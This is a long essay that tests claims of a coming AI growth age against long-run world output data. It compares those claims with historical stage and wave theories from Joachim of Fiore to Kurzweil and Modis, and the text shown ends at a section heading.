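# Transformative AI narratives as stage theories of history, and the test of long-run growth data

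## The claim and the measures needed to test it

Many accounts of advanced artificial intelligence present it as opening a third age of history, after those opened by farming and industry. Writers who take this view often use the term transformative AI for AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the agricultural or the industrial revolution did. Philosophers and economists have proposed similar sequences since at least the eighteenth century, in stage theories of history that present the past as an ordered series of periods, each replacing the last through one main cause. The older theorists had almost no figures to check their stages against, but economists now have estimates of world population and output that reach back thousands of years. The early estimates are rough, but they make it possible to ask whether history moved in such steps, and whether it gives any reason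 to expect another.

For a recent example, the investor Albert Wenger (2026), in *The World After Capital*, argued that digital technology, with AI as its high point, calls for a new age, and that the shift is as profound as those from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. An argument like this contains three claims:

- History divides into periods, with output growing much faster in each than in the one before.
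- A known cause moved the world from each period to the next.
- Another change of the same kind is coming, and AI will bring it.

Crawford (2025), in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, makes all three and attaches numbers to them. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote the study of technological progress, counts the stone age as a separate period, so the AI age is his fourth. He writes that world output grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age and by single-digit percentages in the industrial age. He attributes this acceleration to feedback, in which growth improves the mechanisms that produce growth. If the pattern continues, a fourth age would eventually bring sustained double-digit growth, and he thinks AI is the best candidate to start it.

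Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false. Crawford himself says that the feedback looks smooth and continuous over thousands of years, and that separate steps appear only on a closer look. If the smooth picture is right, the cause is real but the boundaries between ages depend mostly on where a historian chooses to draw them. The growth record could also have clear periods that no single cause explains, because cereals drove growth in one and coal in another.

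The forecast is even more independent. Someone could accept both historical claims but doubt the forecast, because two transitions are a tiny sample for an outside view (a forecast based on the record of similar past cases rather than the details of the present one). The forecast can also be made without the historical claims. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) examines what happens to growth if machines can do essentially all work, including building more machines. Its conclusion that growth would be much faster follows from assumptions about production. The argument uses the past only to show that the growth rate has risen before and so could rise again.

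### Total output, people and income

The usual measure of an economy's output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. Dividing either by population gives output per person, a rough measure of average income. To compare distant places and dates, economists convert these figures into "international dollars", which correct for inflation and differences in the cost of living.

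Total output equals population multiplied by output per person, so an economy can grow through more people, richer people, or both. Until about two centuries ago, growth came mostly from population. The standard long-run estimates come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and the OECD's *The World Economy* summarises them. Between 1000 and 1820, world population rose fourfold and income per person rose by about half. Total output therefore rose about sixfold, but over 820 years that is only about 0.17% a year from population and 0.05% from income. Population supplied more than three quarters of the growth. In the previous millennium, population grew by only a sixth and income per person did not grow. From 1820 to the end of the twentieth century, income per person rose more than eightfold and population more than fivefold, so income became the larger contributor for the first time.

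Maddison called the older pattern "extensive" growth, meaning more people at much the same standard of living. Maddison (2003) also noted in *The World Economy* that the most comprehensive evidence for the centuries before 1820 is on population, which is the part of the total that mattered most. The income figures are much weaker. According to the database that continues Maddison's work, as reported in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024), no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before 1900, and scholars often have to infer early incomes from wages and the size of towns.

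The usual explanation for extensive growth is that premodern economies were Malthusian, a term taken from Thomas Malthus, who wrote on population around 1800. In such economies, extra output mostly goes to supporting more people. A better plough or a new crop feeds more children, the population rises until land is scarce again, and income per person falls back towards subsistence. Traces of this pattern survived well into the industrial period. In work posted by the research centre Equitable Growth, the economist Bradford DeLong plotted world population growth against Maddison's figures for world income per person. The two rose together very closely from the early nineteenth century until roughly the Second World War. The link then broke as the demographic transition (the fall in birth rates that comes with development) spread across much of the world.

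The number of ages to explain therefore depends on the measure. Farming brought an enormous change in population and total output, but it may hardly show up in income per person, because in a Malthusian economy the gains lead to population growth instead. The only unmistakable break in income per person comes with industry. Claims about a sequence of farming, industry and AI must therefore be about total output if they are to rest on two past transitions.

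Total output is also the natural measure for the forecast because it includes what machines produce, whether or not the human population grows. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, observes in *Historical economic growth trends* that if growth depends on the number of people, doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility. Machines that substitute for human labour would remove that limit, since factories can build them faster than families can raise new workers.

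### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. Small growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at its current rate, and is about 70 divided by the percentage rate. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years; at 0.1%, it takes about 700. Over a life of seventy years, an economy growing at 0.1% a year becomes 7% larger, which nobody living in it would notice, while one growing at 3% becomes nearly eight times larger.

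The rule of 70 works because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, and it is accurate only for small growth rates. At 30% a year, it gives a doubling time of 2.3 years, but the true figure is 2.6. For Crawford's ages, it gives a doubling time of 7,000 years at a stone-age rate of 0.01% a year, and about seven years at 10% a year, the bottom of his double-digit range.

Constant percentage growth is exponential. The amount added each year increases in proportion to the size of the economy, so every doubling takes the same time. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling is shorter than the last. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, in which the rate rises as a power of the size of the economy and the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The table compares invented economies that all start with an output of 1 and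 all take 100 years over their first doubling.

| Type of growth | Percentage growth rate | Years taken by successive doublings | Output after 199 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 4 |
| Superexponential, not hyperbolic | Rises by the same small amount each year | 100, 41, 32, 27 | 16 |
| Hyperbolic | Doubles whenever output doubles | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | 200 |

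In the hyperbolic row, the infinitely many doubling times add up to only 200 years, so the formula gives infinite output in year 200. No real economy can do that, so year 200 is only a date by which the formula must have stopped describing the economy.

Which type fits the record depends heavily on the starting date. AI Impacts found that growth rates in DeLong's series for world output, which goes back to prehistory, range over five orders of magnitude, far too widely for a constant rate. Under exponential growth, an economy that doubles in size also doubles the amount it adds each year. In the long series, the yearly addition was about 2.8 to 3.4 times as large after a doubling. Trammell and Korinek describe constant exponential growth, which everyone now alive grew up with, as a recent historical anomaly. AI Impacts also found that growth fell well behind the accelerating trend during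 the twentieth century, and that the acceleration reversed over the last fifty years. It was unsure whether a forecast should give more weight to the long trend or the recent one.

### A higher level or a faster rate

An invention can make the world much richer without permanently changing its growth rate. Two scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) illustrate the difference. In one, AI adoption adds 7% to world output over ten years, an estimate from the bank Goldman Sachs, and growth then returns to its historical 2.07% a year. In the other, growth rises in a straight line from 2.07% in 2026 to 18% in 2045 and stays there.

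The 7% gain is equivalent to a little over three years of ordinary growth. Around 2036 the world reaches the output it would otherwise have reached around 2039, and it keeps that lead permanently without extending it. Economists call this a level effect. In the other scenario, output by 2045 is more than six times its starting value, compared with one and a half times on the old trend, and it continues to double about every four years. This is a growth effect, and only a growth effect could start a new age in the sequence that includes farming and industry.

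The past 150 years show why a one-time rise in the level of output (a level effect) should not be confused with a lasting rise in its growth rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year throughout that time. The long-run rate did not change with the arrival of electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor or the internet. The economy may have needed all of them just to keep growing at 2%, in which case steady growth would be a series of level effects, with AI as the next. Jones still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise the rate, but he expects the process to be slow. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published his essay, highlights one of his illustrative calculations. If AI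 replaced all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19%, which is just under nine years of growth at 2% a year.

Such a gain looks like an acceleration while it is under way. If the 19% is spread over ten years, growth runs at nearly 4% a year, and output figures alone cannot distinguish that decade from the first ten years of a permanent rise in growth. Faster growth does not remove the ambiguity. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, models three scenarios without attaching probabilities to them. GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and in the extreme case it is growing by 15% a year. The model ends in 2030, largely because it leaves out advances in robotics, so the 15% growth in its final year could be the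 start of a new era or part of a one-off gain.

Some technologies could more plausibly change the long-run growth rate than others. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, separated "dynamos", which raise productivity across the economy once firms have reorganised around them, from "microscopes", which improve the process of invention and might therefore raise long-run growth. AI looks like both. But in the kind of model that Korinek and colleagues use, new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate, so a one-time increase in research effort leaves the world with a larger stock of ideas that then grows at its old rate. The rate stays higher only if research effort keeps growing faster than before, which could happen if machines that do research also help to produce more such machines. Korinek and colleagues leave out some important feedback of this sort, and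 say that their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound.

A growth mode, an idea best known from the economist Robin Hanson, is a long period in which output grows at a roughly steady rate, far faster than in the period before. Evidence that AI had started one would be a large, lasting rise in the growth rate of total world output. Growth in a single country would not be enough, since a country can grow at 10% for decades by adopting techniques that others already use. The higher rate would have to last for several doublings of output, so faster growth could be confirmed sooner. At 15% a year output doubles every five years, and two decades of such growth would be fairly convincing. At 4% a doubling takes almost eighteen years, and the question could remain unsettled for half a century. Evidence against an AI growth mode would be a burst of growth that faded back to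 the old rate, or world output that kept growing at 2% or 3% a year while AI was in use throughout the economy.

A slow start is weak evidence against the claim that AI will be transformative. Steam power came into use in Britain in the late eighteenth century, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its productivity gains came only after 1830, because the sectors that used it early were a small part of the economy. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites his finding as a reason for patience with AI. Syverson (2026), who like Jones starts from the history of general-purpose technologies, treats the size and duration of any AI acceleration as open questions.

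GDP also leaves out much that people care about. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based research may do more for human well-being through better health than through growth. An AI that gave the average person several more decades of healthy life would transform society by almost any standard, but it might not produce a new growth mode.

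## How stage and wave theories of history are built

Theories that divide the past into ages and expect a new one are much older than growth statistics. Nyirkos (2025), in *Historical periodization, the end of history, and the future of transhumanism*, traced a long line of them back to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot in Calabria who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Joachim's followers expected the third age to begin in 1260. They counted 42 generations from Adam to David and another 42 from David to Jesus, and assumed that their own age would last no longer than 42 generations of thirty years each.

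Joachim's scheme already has the six parts of a full stage theory:

- a unit that develops, which for Joachim was humanity's relation to God
- a series of periods in a fixed order
- a cause that moves the unit from one period to the next, here a divine plan
- a direction, from obedience to written rules towards direct knowledge of God
- an end point, the age of the Spirit
- a threshold, meaning that the theorist's own time stands just before the last period or at its start

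The unit and the periods make up the claim that history divides into ages. The cause is a separate claim, and the forecast depends on the direction, the end point and the threshold. Not every theorist uses all six parts. Nyirkos warns against seeing Joachim's influence everywhere, since people can sort history into past, present and future without having read him.

### Smith, Comte, Marx and Toffler

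Adam Smith used a stage theory to explain why property law differs between societies. In the *Lectures on Jurisprudence*, which he gave at Glasgow in the 1760s, he named four ages: hunters, shepherds, agriculture and commerce. He imagined ten or twelve people settling on an uninhabited island, where they live by hunting, fishing and picking wild fruit. As their numbers grow, hunting becomes too uncertain to feed them, so they tame animals, which takes less skill than growing crops. When the population outgrows its herds, they turn to farming. Later they specialise and exchange their surpluses, first with each other and then with other nations, which brings about the age of commerce.

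Smith argued that each age has more property to protect than the last, and so more law. He told his students that theft was punished with immediate death in Tartary, where people lived by their herds, but hardly mattered among North American hunters, who owned almost nothing. His sequence put herding before farming, yet North American peoples grew maize without ever having kept flocks. Smith replied that the women planted only a few stalks and that the corn merely seasoned the meat. But maize was a staple for many peoples of eastern North America, so he was playing down the evidence against his sequence.

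Smith's fourth and last age was commerce. He thought a commercial society that had fully stocked and cultivated its land, and traded what it did not need, had done all it could for its own comfort. He gave no dates for the ages, and he thought different peoples were living in different ages at the same time. Britain had already reached commerce, so in his theory it had no further threshold to cross.

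Auguste Comte, a French philosopher who wanted to make the study of society a science, claimed in *Positive Philosophy*, which dates from the 1830s, that the human mind necessarily follows a law of three states. Under this law, every branch of knowledge begins in a theological state, in which people explain events by the acts of gods. It then passes through a metaphysical state, in which they replace the gods with abstract forces. In the final, positive or scientific state, they stop looking for ultimate causes and study the regular relations between observable facts.

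Comte also argued that the stages had to come in this order. People need facts to build a theory, but without some theory they cannot tell which facts matter. Early humans could escape this circle only because religion gave them a theory that needed no evidence. Theology and science were too opposed for people to move directly from one to the other, so metaphysics had to come between them. The simplest and most general sciences reached the positive state first, beginning with astronomy, then physics, chemistry and physiology. Only the study of society remained, and Comte wrote his book to make it positive too. The positive state would then be complete, and although knowledge would keep growing, the system could "never again change its character".

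Comte cited individual lives as evidence for his law of three stages. Each of us, he wrote, was a theologian in childhood, a metaphysician in youth and a natural philosopher in adulthood, as anyone who is up to date can confirm. The requirement to be up to date protects the law from refutation, because Comte could dismiss a devout adult as behind the times.

In *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Karl Marx started from the forces of production, roughly the tools, skills and labour that a society can use, rather than from the general development of the human mind. People who produce together also stand in relations of production, which in legal terms are property relations. At first these relations help the forces of production to grow. Eventually they hold the forces back, and an era of social revolution begins. Law, politics, religion and philosophy change sooner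 or later as a result.

Marx listed the Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois modes of production, "in broad outline", as epochs of economic progress. He called the bourgeois mode the last antagonistic one and wrote that the prehistory of human society closes with it. Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels later dropped the Asiatic mode and listed four forms: tribal, ancient, feudal and capitalist. They could revise the epochs and keep the same mechanism of historical change, so evidence against a particular list of epochs does not refute the mechanism.

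The mechanism is hard to test. Marx held that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces for which it has room. This claim could be tested strictly if someone could measure that room in advance. Without such a measure, the only sign that an order has run out of room is its fall.

The American writer Alvin Toffler, who had been a Marxist in his youth, published the best-known modern version, *The Third Wave*, in 1980. He held that the agricultural wave began around 8000 BC and dominated until the industrial wave took over some time between 1650 and 1750. He placed the start of the third wave in the United States in the decade from about 1955, when white-collar and service workers first outnumbered blue-collar workers there and computers, commercial jets and the birth control pill came into wide use. Despite the title, this is a stage theory, because although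 the waves are fronts of change that overlap for a while, each leaves behind a new civilisation that largely replaces the old one.

Toffler was less clear about the cause of the third wave than about agriculture and industry. Time's review of *The Third Wave* treated computers as the cause, but Toffler thought that single-factor labels narrowed people's understanding. He told readers that the book was not an objective forecast and that they should allow for uncertainty wherever it said "will". He also said that the book starts from the assumption that its readers are "the final generation of an old civilization". The claim that the present is a threshold, often a stage theory's most striking conclusion, is therefore a premise of his book.

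### Henry Adams and the law of acceleration

Toffler also thought the waves were getting faster. The first took thousands of years and the second three hundred, and he expected the third to take a few decades. More than seventy years earlier, the American historian Henry Adams had tried to turn a similar impression of acceleration into a mathematical law, in two essays that used different methods.

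In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), Adams took coal as his measure of progress. He estimated that the power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of the rise came from better engines, which got three to four times as much power from each ton in 1900 as in 1840, so the tonnage must have doubled only about every fourteen or fifteen years. As a check, he started with the 30,000 horsepower of a ship that a traveller could take across the ocean in 1905. Halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

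Adams had no such figures for the period before about 1820. For the eighteenth century, he suggested that a doubling time of 25 or 50 years would do, since the number mattered little once people admitted the acceleration. He also wrote that a formula taken from explosions or the growth of plants would serve as well as the rule of squares that he preferred. These formulas predict very different futures, and Adams knew it, because he remarked a few pages later that a mind that grew like a vegetable would reach a limit. He still concluded that the law was as constant as any in mechanics, and that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

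Doubling every ten years is exponential growth at a constant rate of about 7% a year, so even Adams's best data did not show a rising growth rate. At that rate, the world's power would have grown about a thousandfold over the twentieth century. World energy use rose roughly tenfold, and improvements in engines are far too small to account for the difference.

Adams's second essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", dates from January 1909 and appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He borrowed the idea of phases from physical chemistry, where a substance changes abruptly from ice to water to steam. Thought, he proposed, had passed from a religious phase to a mechanical one in about 1600, and electricity had started a third in about 1900. He then assumed that each phase lasts for the square root of the number of years in the phase before:

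- The mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900.
- The electric phase would last about 17.5 years, until 1917.
- An "ethereal" phase of pure mathematical thought would last about four years, and would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

Applied backwards, the rule gave the religious phase 90,000 years. Adams added that if the mechanical phase really lasted 400 years, the final date would move to about 2025, because the next two phases would last 20 years (the square root of 400) and about 4.5 years (the square root of 20). *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts Adams as a forerunner of later predictions of runaway technological progress, such as Ray Kurzweil's, and reports that he expected a vertical rise by or before 2025. But his main date was 1921, with 2025 as a fallback, and he did not derive either date directly from coal.

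The square-root rule also gives different answers depending on the unit of time. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electric phase should have lasted 60 months and ended in 1905. Measured in centuries, the mechanical phase lasted 3, whose square root is about 1.7, so the electric phase should last until about 2073. A law of nature cannot depend on the choice of unit. Adams presented the calculation as a guess at what a trained physicist might do. He also allowed that the process might end in an indefinitely long stationary period, which he had treated as an outdated belief five years earlier.

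### Theories of recurring waves

Other theorists described repeating waves. In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev studied prices, wages, interest rates and other series for Britain, France and the United States. He removed the long-run trend, smoothed out shorter fluctuations, and found about two and a half long waves since the 1780s. Each lasted around fifty years, with an upswing of two or three decades followed by a downswing of similar length. He thought capitalism itself produced the waves, partly through the need to replace its longest-lived equipment, such as railways and canals.

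Two and a half cycles are very few for establishing a regular period. Smoothing is also a problem, because averaging a series of random numbers can produce a curve that looks like a business cycle, as Eugen Slutsky, who worked at Kondratiev's institute, showed in 1927. Kondratiev's idea was also politically dangerous. Soviet critics attacked him for implying that capitalism recovers from every long depression and so has no obvious last stage. The authorities arrested him in 1930 and executed him in 1938.

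The economist Joseph Schumpeter proposed a clearer cause for the long waves in *Business Cycles* (1939). He argued that innovations come in clusters because the first successful entrepreneurs make it easier for others to follow. Entrepreneurs borrow to build new plants, which brings a boom. Competition then reduces their profits, older firms fail, and the economy contracts until the next cluster. In a 1940 review, Simon Kuznets asked why major innovations should arrive about every fifty years, and doubted that the evidence established such cycles.

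Carlota Perez relied less on regular timing in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counted five technological revolutions since the 1770s: the first factories, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and information technology. Each begins with an installation period, in which heavy investment in the new technology usually inflates a bubble. After a crash, governments and firms adapt their institutions, and a deployment period spreads the benefits through the economy. Her sequence mainly describes the relation between finance and production, and it can repeat as long as people keep inventing technologies that many industries can use.

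Wave theories have periods and a cause, but no final period. They have a direction of sorts, because each wave leaves a larger stock of technology, but the pattern stays the same. They are consistent with the steady US growth that Jones described, whereas a stage theorist would expect growth to depart from its long-run average in a new age.

### Popper's argument and Berlin's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case against historicism, his word for the belief that history follows laws of development that people can use to predict its future. He first published his argument in journal articles in 1944 and 1945, and turned it into a book in 1957.

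Popper began with prediction in science. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, scientific predictions are usually conditional, meaning that if X happens, Y will follow. Astronomers can also make unconditional predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, by combining their laws with knowledge that the required conditions hold. Long-term predictions of this kind are possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, which the solar system comes close to being and human society does not.

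Popper also distinguished universal laws from trends. A law applies wherever its conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Coal power doubled every ten years for sixty years under particular conditions of mining, engine design and demand. Adams called this trend a law and extended it without investigating how long those conditions would last.

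Popper came to think that these points showed only that historicism was a poor method. For a refutation he relied on the growth of knowledge. Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism*, put the argument in five steps, which run in substance as follows:

1. Growing knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific means how knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.
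4. A science of history that forecasts as theoretical physics does is therefore impossible.
5. Historicists are therefore aiming at something that nobody can achieve.

Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions, as many Marxists do, would have to accept the first step. A discussion in Mises Wire points out that the argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper defended that step by arguing that anyone who could predict a future discovery would already know it, so it would no longer be a future discovery.

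Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, objected on moral grounds to theories that explain historical change by some large abstraction, such as the masses or the spirit of an age. He gave the lecture later printed as *Historical inevitability* (1955) at the London School of Economics in May 1953, opening a series in memory of Comte. Its original title was "History as an Alibi", according to the bibliography of his work at Wolfson College, Oxford. *History, Freedom, and Responsibility*, an article on the lecture, summarises his argument that if such forces make every action inevitable, individuals have no real alternatives, and it becomes improper to blame anyone for what they did.

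This objection cannot prove that history is open, since an uncomfortable consequence may still be true. Berlin also needed a strong view of free will. *A Critical Commentary on Isaiah Berlin's Philosophy of History* (2020) attributes to him the view that a person could have decided differently whatever the earlier conditions were, a view many philosophers reject. The objection still has practical force against forecasters who call an outcome inevitable while helping to bring it about. It has much less force against someone who calls the same outcome likely, because that leaves people room to change it.

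### Which theories survive

Popper's fifth step goes further than the first four justify. Someone who cannot predict what a discovery will contain may still predict other facts about discoveries. A drug company does not know which of its hundred candidate compounds will work, but it can estimate roughly how many will from past trials. Knowledge also influences some parts of history much more than others. Demographers can forecast the number of seventy-year-olds in 2060 fairly well because those people are already alive, even though society is neither isolated nor stationary.

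The second step also applies only to knowledge that nobody has yet, not to the spread of existing techniques. Toffler observed that many nineteenth-century Europeans correctly foresaw bigger cities, faster transport and mass education. They could already see railways and factories at work, and had only to predict that more places would adopt them. Toffler chose examples that had come true, so they are weak evidence of how often such forecasts succeed. But they show that major social change is sometimes predictable in outline.

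Popper's argument works best against Comte and Adams. Comte claimed to know the permanent form of all future knowledge, which the second step of the argument rules out. Adams mistook a trend for a law. Toffler partly protected himself by disclaiming any scientific forecast, but his series of three shrinking durations is at best a trend, and the disclaimer leaves little reason to expect it to continue. Kondratiev is open to the same criticism if he is read as predicting another wave every fifty years.

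Smith's theory is almost unaffected, because he made conditional claims about what people do when hunting or herding no longer feeds them, and he forecast nothing. Those claims can still be false, and the maize growers of North America are evidence against his fixed order of stages. The causal parts of Schumpeter's and Perez's theories are also unaffected, because they describe what happens after a major technology arrives and don't need to predict what it will be.

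Marx is the hardest case, and his defenders have replied in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of the philosophical replies. In 1968 Maurice Cornforth argued that Marxism is a rational approach to social problems that Popper had misrepresented as a set of dogmas. In 1980 Richard Hudelson argued that Marx did not hold many of the views Popper attributed to historicists and did not confuse trends with laws. He added that Popper had failed to show that laws of social development are impossible or unknowable. The American Marxist George Novack defended forecasting itself, holding in *Understanding History* that the purpose of any science is to know in order to foresee and act.

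Hudelson's reply is the strongest because Marx's text partly supports it. Marx proposed a mechanism, the conflict between productive forces and property relations, and not just a trend. When he wrote of determining economic changes with the precision of natural science, he was describing how to study revolutions, not claiming to date future ones. But he also wrote that the bourgeois mode of production is the last antagonistic one, which the mechanism does not imply. If productive forces keep growing, they could outgrow the next set of property relations too. A defender can keep the mechanism and give up the end point, which is roughly what Popper's argument requires.

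Some writers on both sides have focused on motives instead. The website Socialist Studies portrays Berlin as defending the comfortable liberal life of British academics. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism*, a philosopher's paper on Popper, recalls that its author first read him among people who assumed that an argument with an anti-revolutionary conclusion must contain a mistake. Popper clearly wanted to undermine revolutionary politics, but this has no bearing on whether the second step is true.

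Theorists who retreat to conditional laws must also answer the charge that those laws are trivial. *In memory of Sir Karl Raimund Popper* reconstructs Popper's criticism as a series of fallback positions: historical laws do not exist; if they exist, nobody can know them; and if people can know them, they are trivial. "If food runs short, people will look for other food" is hard to refute but predicts almost nothing. A useful model has to state its mechanism precisely enough to give quantitative predictions that could turn out wrong.

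Trammell and Korinek's research on machines that can do essentially all work meets this requirement, and Popper did not object to conditional forecasts of this kind. His argument applies to whether and when anyone will build such machines. That depends partly on discoveries nobody has made, so the historical record cannot settle it. A confident prediction that growth will stay at 2% or 3% a year faces the same uncertainty, because it also depends on assumptions about future discoveries.

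The table sets out the parts of each theory.

| Theorist | What develops | Periods | Cause of change | Direction | End point | The theorist's own time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | A society's way of getting a living | Hunting, herding, farming, commerce | Population pressure, then specialisation | More property and more law | None beyond commerce | Already in the age of commerce |
| Comte | The human mind | Theological, metaphysical, positive | The need for a theory before facts can accumulate | Towards scientific explanation | A permanent positive state | One science short of completion |
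| Marx | The economic structure of society | Asiatic, ancient, feudal, bourgeois | Productive forces outgrow property relations | Growing productive forces | Close of "prehistory" | In the last antagonistic epoch |
| Toffler | Civilisation | Agricultural, industrial, third wave | New technology, with no single cause for the third wave | Faster and faster change | None stated | Between the second and third waves |
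| Adams | Human thought | Religious, mechanical, electric, ethereal | Attraction by the forces of nature | Each phase far shorter than the last | 1921, or about 2025 | Start of the electric phase |
| Kondratiev | The capitalist economy | Upswings and downswings, about 50 years in all | Replacement of long-lived equipment | Repeats around a rising trend | None | Start of a downswing |
| Schumpeter | The capitalist economy | Booms and contractions | Clusters of innovation | Repeats with new industries | None | In the third long wave |
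| Perez | Technology, finance and institutions | Five revolutions, each with installation and deployment | Investors move first and institutions adapt later | Repeats with new technologies | None | Between installation and deployment |

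## What AI narratives share with stage theories

Most well-known accounts of advanced AI use some parts of a stage theory, but only Ray Kurzweil's uses all six. Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularised the word "singularity" for a period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expects AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with machines around 2045.

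### Kurzweil's six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divided the history of information into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a last epoch in which intelligence spreads from Earth until it saturates the universe and "the universe wakes up". Each epoch uses the methods of the one before to create the next, so DNA produced brains and brains produced technology. Order increases as the epochs progress. Kurzweil thought the move from the fourth epoch to the fifth was in its early stages. He called the singularity a "destiny" and treated its arrival as certain, though he left open how much good or harm would come of it.

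*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) attributes the sequence to a law that progress speeds up because people use the best methods from one stage to build the next. As a technology becomes cheaper, people also put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself rises. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but a new method replaces it and growth continues. The paper's best evidence is a series of 49 calculators and computers. The computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001, while engineers moved through five kinds of hardware.

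The weak step is the assumption that a new method will replace each one that reaches its limits. Feedback explains why progress speeds up while a method can still be improved, but it cannot guarantee that someone will find the next method. Five kinds of hardware in a row make a sixth likely. But calling this pattern a law, and extending it from computers to all of evolution, means claiming to know about discoveries that nobody has made, which is the kind of claim Popper's argument rules out.

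For longer periods Kurzweil used milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plotted the number of years from each milestone to the next against how long ago it happened, on scales where every step is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the web. He expected critics to say that he had picked convenient events, so he added fifteen lists from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they gave much the same line.

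That line may reflect how people make lists. Suppose the gap after each milestone is always half the time from that milestone to the present. The milestones then fall 8, 4, 2 and 1 billion years ago and so on, which gives a perfectly straight line, and they crowd together without limit at the date of the chart. A compiler in 1800 with the same preference for recent events would have drawn the same line, with the crowding in 1800. The agreement among the lists is good evidence that Kurzweil did not choose events to suit himself, but nearly all the compilers looked back from about the same date, so they could easily share a bias.

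He also wrote that the world was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth first becomes noticeable and then explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, only an apparent bend whose position depends on where the chart ends. If something grows by 10% a year, its line stays in the bottom tenth of the chart until about 24 years before the right-hand edge, whether the chart covers one century or two. Every generation living on such a curve could therefore place itself at the threshold.

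Kurzweil's 2001 essay also contains a forecast that can be checked against growth statistics. He noted that policy makers treated 3.5% a year as the safe limit for US growth, and predicted that the underlying rate would keep doubling about every decade. Starting from 3.5% in 2001, growth would reach 7% in 2011, 14% in 2021 and nearly 20% in 2026. US growth has averaged a little over 2% since 2001. Kurzweil argued that official figures miss improvements in quality and so understate growth by a percentage point or more a year, but an error of that size cannot close a gap of more than fifteen points.

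### Many S-curves or one

The physicist Theodore Modis supplied much of the milestone data in Kurzweil's book and drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. Fisher and Severini describe a long rivalry between the two over the shape of the curve. Modis holds that anything subject to competition meets natural limits and so follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off. On this view, Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential.

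In a logistic curve, the usual S-curve, a quantity x with a ceiling K grows each year at the rate r(1 − x/K), where r is the initial rate. At 1% of the ceiling it grows at 99% of its initial rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90% of that rate. Early data therefore contain almost no information about the ceiling. The slowdown becomes obvious only near the midpoint, where the growth rate has halved and the yearly additions are largest. If human progress has reached that point, as Modis thinks, the pace of change should now begin to fall.

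Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks that each successive curve is steeper than the last, so the total keeps growing exponentially. Whether it does depends on how high each new ceiling is and how soon it arrives. If every new technology raises the ceiling tenfold and comes twenty years after the one before, the total grows by about 12% a year indefinitely. If the ceiling rises tenfold, then fourfold, then twofold and then hardly at all, the curves together form one larger S-curve. Evidence that individual technologies level off is compatible with either outcome. Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

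Modis made at least one forecast that others could check. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and concluded that use would settle at about 72%. Fisher and Severini compare this with use in the United States, which is around 92% and still rising. Modis had called the figure notional, but his method should have handled this case easily, since a share of a population cannot exceed 100% and has to level off somewhere. The forecast was probably too low partly because smartphones arrived a few years later and brought in people who had never wanted a computer at home. This looks like Kurzweil's cascade, with a second curve starting on top of the first, but also like Modis's ceiling, because the cascade must stop at 100%.

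World output has no such obvious limit, so the choice of curve matters more there and the data constrain it less. Fisher and Severini criticise both men for assuming the shape they claim to find, and suggest asking instead whether innovations remove bottlenecks faster than new ones appear. If they do, growth accelerates, and if the two keep pace, growth stays steady. This question is closer to the one economists ask in their models of AI.

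### Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Karnofsky

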